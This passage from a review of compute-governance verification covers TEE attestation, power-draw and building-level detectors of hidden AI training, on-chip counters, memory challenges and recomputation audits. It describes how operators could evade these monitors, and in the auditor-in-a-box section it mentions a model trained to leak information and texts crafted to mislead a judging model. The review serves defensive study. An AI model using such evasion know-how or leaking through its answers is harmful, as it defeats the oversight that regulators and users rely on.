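Attestation supports accuracy because the program in the TEE can write and sign the log entries itself. It supports compliance because the verifier can read the program and compare its hash with the launch measurement, as long as the measurement covers everything that affects the program's behaviour. The operator can also enforce rules without exposing users. For example, an age limit could require a signature from a separate authorisation program, so nobody has to link a person's identity to their conversations.

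Attestation does not prove that the attested VM is the only workload on a machine, because the host can run a second confidential VM beside it. The hardware isolates the two VMs from each other, so the first cannot detect the second.

A verifier could narrow this gap by asking every GPU for fresh attestation reports. But each report describes the GPU at one moment, so the host could reset a GPU, use it for something else and return it before the next request. Chips that the verifier doesn't know about would send no reports. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task, and suggest using intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and staff interviews.

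### What 1% of a data centre can do

Suppose the operator secretly diverts 1% of the 10,000 GPUs, and each performs 10^15 operations per second:

```
hidden GPUs:    10,000 × 0.01 = 100
hidden speed:   100 × 10^15   = 10^17 operations per second
time to 10^24:  10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days
```

A treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, sets its strict threshold at 10^24 operations. Gloria Z roughly estimates how long a hidden run on 100 GPUs would take to reach that total, and rounds the time to about 100 days. Training seldom uses a chip's full speed, and at 40% of it the run would take about 290 days. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union's AI Act uses a higher threshold of 10^25 operations. The same 100 GPUs would take more than three years to reach it, even at full speed.

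To rule out a hidden run of 10^24 operations over a year, the verifier would have to account for all but about 0.3% of the data centre's capacity. Honest records can easily be off by more than that. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. An honest operator might therefore declare a run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The difference is five times the treaty threshold, and a verifier who accepts such differences gives a dishonest operator room to hide a run.

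The same report describes the general remedy, compute accounting. The verifier subtracts the total work it has checked from the work the chips could have done. The difference is the most work the operator could be hiding. The verifier therefore needs ways to measure the chips' activity without relying on the operator's word.

### Counting operations on the chip

The most direct way would be to build a counter into every AI chip. Ansari compares three designs:

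- Thousands of small security blocks, spread across the chip, each deduct operations from a licensed allowance. On an H100, 10,000 such blocks would take up less than 1% of the chip's area.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors all instructions and data going to and from the AI chip.
- The operator's existing chips report their performance counters, which the H100 already has. Engineers designed these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers this option the weakest against a dishonest operator.

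Ansari rates on-chip counting as still requiring research, citing the lack of working prototypes. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have the feature.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers where such logic could go. One option is the small control processors already on the GPU, which can read the chip's state directly and are hard to tamper with. Another is the network cards, which carry traffic between servers and can read GPU memory. A counter also has to keep its total when the power goes off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests putting ordinary flash memory in a secure enclosure and filtering its power supply, so that an attacker can't cause errors by changing the voltage.

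Detailed counters can also leak information about the work they measure. Gloria Z points to CounterSEVeillance, an attack that used performance counters to recover secrets from confidential VMs. A counter for governance would have to report enough to check a declaration without revealing a company's model or its users' data.

### Reading the power supply

A power meter works with existing chips, and the verifier can own it. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of one H200's power use. From these, a classifier could tell training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Gargiulo then disguised training as inference in four ways. For three of them, a detector that had not seen that disguise before still caught at least 99% of the training.

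A detector trained on known tricks may miss a new one. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded an H200's current during permitted work and flagged anything that differed from it. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 GPUs would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would need a much lower rate or an easy way to investigate each alarm.

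The method also depends on clean reference recordings, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training. A routine test would not have revealed the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The experiment used one GPU and a model with only 168 million parameters.

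Measuring how much work a GPU has done is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, begin with a simple sum:

```
total energy = declared operations × energy per declared operation
             + hidden operations × energy per hidden operation
             + overhead
```

The meter shows only total energy use. On an A100, an operation in the declared number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. An operator could process data that needs little energy, claim to have processed data that needs more, and use the difference for hidden work. A hidden operation in a more compact format can use as little as 0.51 picojoules, so the energy saved on each declared operation can power about two hidden ones.

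Hidden work also needs time on the machine. In the worst case, declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity and leaves 58% free. The compact format runs up to twice as fast, so the hidden work could equal at most 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared format. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity without raising total energy use above what a run without hidden work might use.

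The limit falls if the verifier knows more. The last column of the table applies the limits to the 10,000-GPU example. Kimpson and colleagues measured single GPUs and do not give limits for a whole facility, so these times give only a sense of scale.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot rule out | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power use and the declared number format | 116% of capacity | 1 day |
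| Also the energy cost of the declared work, from running it again | 34% | 3 days |
| Also that hidden work resembles two measured language-model computations | 7.1% | 16 days |
| Also that the GPU was already warm and loaded | 5.9% | 20 days |

Even 5.9% is far above the 0.3% the example requires. Repeating the declared work lowers the limit only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator's GPU ran. Otherwise the limit stays near 100%. No method of observing the clock speed is ready for use.

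A meter for the whole building is easier to install than one for each GPU. Large training runs alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use rise and fall. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a detector for this rhythm. With five minutes of data and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the detector caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. Small-scale tests suggest that this disguise would also require 93% to 267% more computing.

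These results are for a run that uses most of the data centre. The simulation gives the main job 90% of the power for AI work. It also includes four small training runs, each with 1.25%, as normal background in both the honest and dishonest cases. A hidden run on 1% of the GPUs would look much like one of these. Building-level metering is therefore a promising way to catch an operator who secretly uses most of a data centre for training, but not one who diverts a few racks.

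### Networks, memory and repeated work

A forbidden model is of limited use if it cannot leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records hashes of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A cluster that the verifier trusts can later check the data behind those hashes without revealing the data to the verifier. The device makes it harder to smuggle out the results of hidden work, but does not directly prevent the work. Others would still have to search for secret transmitters and, presumably, for disks being carried out.

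Devices between the servers could capture the data that GPUs exchange during a computation. According to Baker and colleagues, using such data to show that a cluster ran only the declared work is an unsolved problem.

Timed memory challenges are meant to detect work that takes up GPU memory. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data. At unpredictable moments, the verifier asked for a calculation that had to read those data. If the operator had moved them to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. In one test, a model with 72 billion parameters pushed some of the data out of GPU memory and visibly delayed the answer.

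A small model could fit in the other 20 GB and go unnoticed. The design also accepts answers from another GPU of the same type, so an operator with a spare GPU could use it to answer in place of the one being tested. Monfared and colleagues found almost no loss of speed for legitimate work but did not measure how often the test gives a wrong result. An honest operator loses three-quarters of the GPU's memory to random data. Challenges based on the declared model's own weights would avoid that waste.

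Random recomputation tests whether the log entries are true. Gloria Z describes a system in which all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway and an auditor picks packets at random. The operator has to show that each chosen packet belongs to work it had already logged, then repeat that work in a confidential VM. If 1% of the entries are false, checking only 299 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, however large the data centre is. Overstating the amount of computation in every entry by 1% would be much harder to catch, because the auditor would have to measure computation that precisely.

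Recomputation cannot find work that the operator never logged, but combined with other methods it can help a verifier check that the log is complete. An operator who diverts 100 GPUs has to explain what they were doing. If the log lists them as idle, a power meter on those GPUs should show that they were busy, and if it lists invented work, recomputation may expose it. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could design code and data to fool a partial check, and nobody yet has reliable tests for that.

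### An auditor in a box

Some rules concern a company's private records more than its chips. A regulator might want to know whether a company trained a model on its customers' conversations, but the company would not want to hand over its training data. The regulator could answer such questions with the auditor-in-a-box design. Both sides sign a plan for an open language model inside a TEE, and each step of the plan is either a short program or a prompt for a named model.

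In one example, an AI company wants to look for misuse in a user's conversations without having its staff read them:

1. The company stores the conversations encrypted, with a key that only the TEE holds.
2. A model in the TEE compares the company's question with a published monitoring policy. If the question goes beyond the policy, the process stops.
3. The model applies the approved question to the conversations.
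4. A fixed program removes results that contain personal details or describe too few people.
5. After a final check against the policy, the TEE releases the result.

For a regular audit, the plan could allow one yes-or-no answer a week, which is at most 52 bits a year.

The model will sometimes be wrong, so the design lets an accused party appeal by submitting more evidence or proposing a fairer version of the question. The TEE evaluates the appeal under prompts that both sides have signed. A public record lists every appeal, so others can see if a party keeps adjusting its evidence until the answer changes.

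The two sides have to trust the model as well as the hardware. Both can inspect an open model, but a dishonest side can also practise on its own copy until it finds a text that misleads the model. A secret model would be harder to fool, but its maker could train it to leak information through its answers. The two sides could reduce both risks by using several models from different countries and releasing only the answer that most of them give.

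A more basic weakness is that if the company chooses which records to submit, it can leave out incriminating ones, and the TEE will correctly process the incomplete set. An auditor would need direct access to the company's systems to check that the records are complete.

### Attested training on GPUs without a TEE

Many GPUs still in use, including NVIDIA's A100, have no TEE. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) use a confidential VM to supervise training on such GPUs. Their scheme checks only whether a company trained its model with differential privacy as promised. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result.

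During training, each example produces a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust the model's weights. Differential privacy limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise to the total:

update = (sum of limited gradients + noise) / number of examples

The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave it out. Ge and colleagues prevent this as follows:

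1. The confidential VM keeps the trusted copy of the model and determines which examples the GPU should use.
2. The GPU computes the gradients, limits their size and sends the VM the average. It can't change its answer afterwards.
3. The VM secretly decides, with a probability of 10%, whether to check this step. If so, it repeats the calculation in the background.
4. The VM generates the noise and updates the model. It then sends the GPU the number from which it generated the noise, so that the GPU can make the same update.
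5. If all the checks pass, the VM releases the finished model with a certificate.

If each step has a 10% chance of being checked, a company that falsifies 50 steps has a 99.5% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9^50). In the tests with language models, 50 steps were less than 1% of the training. Checking at this rate made training 4.4% to 14.9% slower than ordinary differentially private training on the same GPU. Training entirely inside the VM would have taken eight to nine times as long.

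The VM has to tolerate small rounding differences, which a dishonest company could use to push the model a little at each step. The VM therefore keeps running records of these differences and stops the training if they exceed a fixed limit.

A company that falsifies only five steps still has a 59% chance of avoiding every check. Ge and colleagues found that up to 50 false steps improved the model only slightly and did not measurably increase the leakage of training data. But they tested attacks meant to make the model more accurate. In their worst-case analysis, an attacker who targets one person could increase the privacy loss by a factor of hundreds. The certificate is therefore better evidence against ordinary corner-cutting than against an attempt to expose a particular person.

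The language models in the tests had at most a few hundred million parameters, and larger models would need more processor power for the checks. The scheme is meant for older GPUs, but the experiments used one recent GPU, an RTX PRO 6000, and treated it as untrusted.

The scheme also depends on AMD's SEV-SNP. If the company that trains the model owns the server, it could use one of the attacks that forge SEV-SNP reports to certify training that never followed the rules. Even a genuine certificate covers only one model, and the company could train and deploy another without any noise.

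### Trusting another country's chip makers

States that rely on each other's attestation reports also have to trust the companies that certify the chips' keys. Chinese inspectors checking an American data centre, for example, would depend on certificates from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, all subject to American law. Gloria Z considers this the biggest open question about using TEEs for AI governance.

One response is to require reports from several vendors. This guards against a flaw or a dishonest employee at one company, but does little against a government that can give orders to all of them. A chip from each side would help more, because each country could rely on its own vendor's report, though a flaw in either chip could then leak private data.

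Another response is to make the chips open to inspection. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square are developing open designs for security chips, and some commercial products, such as Chromebooks, already use open designs. Ansari reports that some researchers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra as the basis for a processor that monitors AI chips. These designs cover only the small component that holds keys and checks firmware, rather than a whole GPU.

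An open design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors would have to scan finished chips and compare them with the design, and Baker and colleagues list this as a problem for further research. Someone still has to create or certify each chip's key, unless chips can derive their own, as the Trustless TEE Initiative hopes.

Baker and colleagues also consider keeping the trusted parts outside the AI chips. Both countries could inspect and approve separate devices, such as network monitors and power meters, and attach them to existing servers. These devices would be simpler than a GPU, so they would be easier to examine, but they would provide less detail about the chips' work.

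Gloria Z is optimistic that commercial demand will improve the tools. Software for private AI services such as Apple's and WhatsApp's already checks attestation before it sends a customer's data, and an auditor could use much the same process. Companies would then be extending a product they already sell, rather than building a verification system because a government told them to. NVIDIA's progress from one protected GPU to eight within three years supports part of this argument.

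Companies have less commercial reason to solve the problems that matter most between states. Gloria Z acknowledges that a company gains little from making its service resistant to an extreme adversary. Intel and AMD still exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat models, which most cloud customers can tolerate but a treaty inspector can't. Customers of a private AI service want to know what happens to their own conversations, but they don't need proof that the data centre is doing nothing else, so commercial demand is unlikely to produce that proof.
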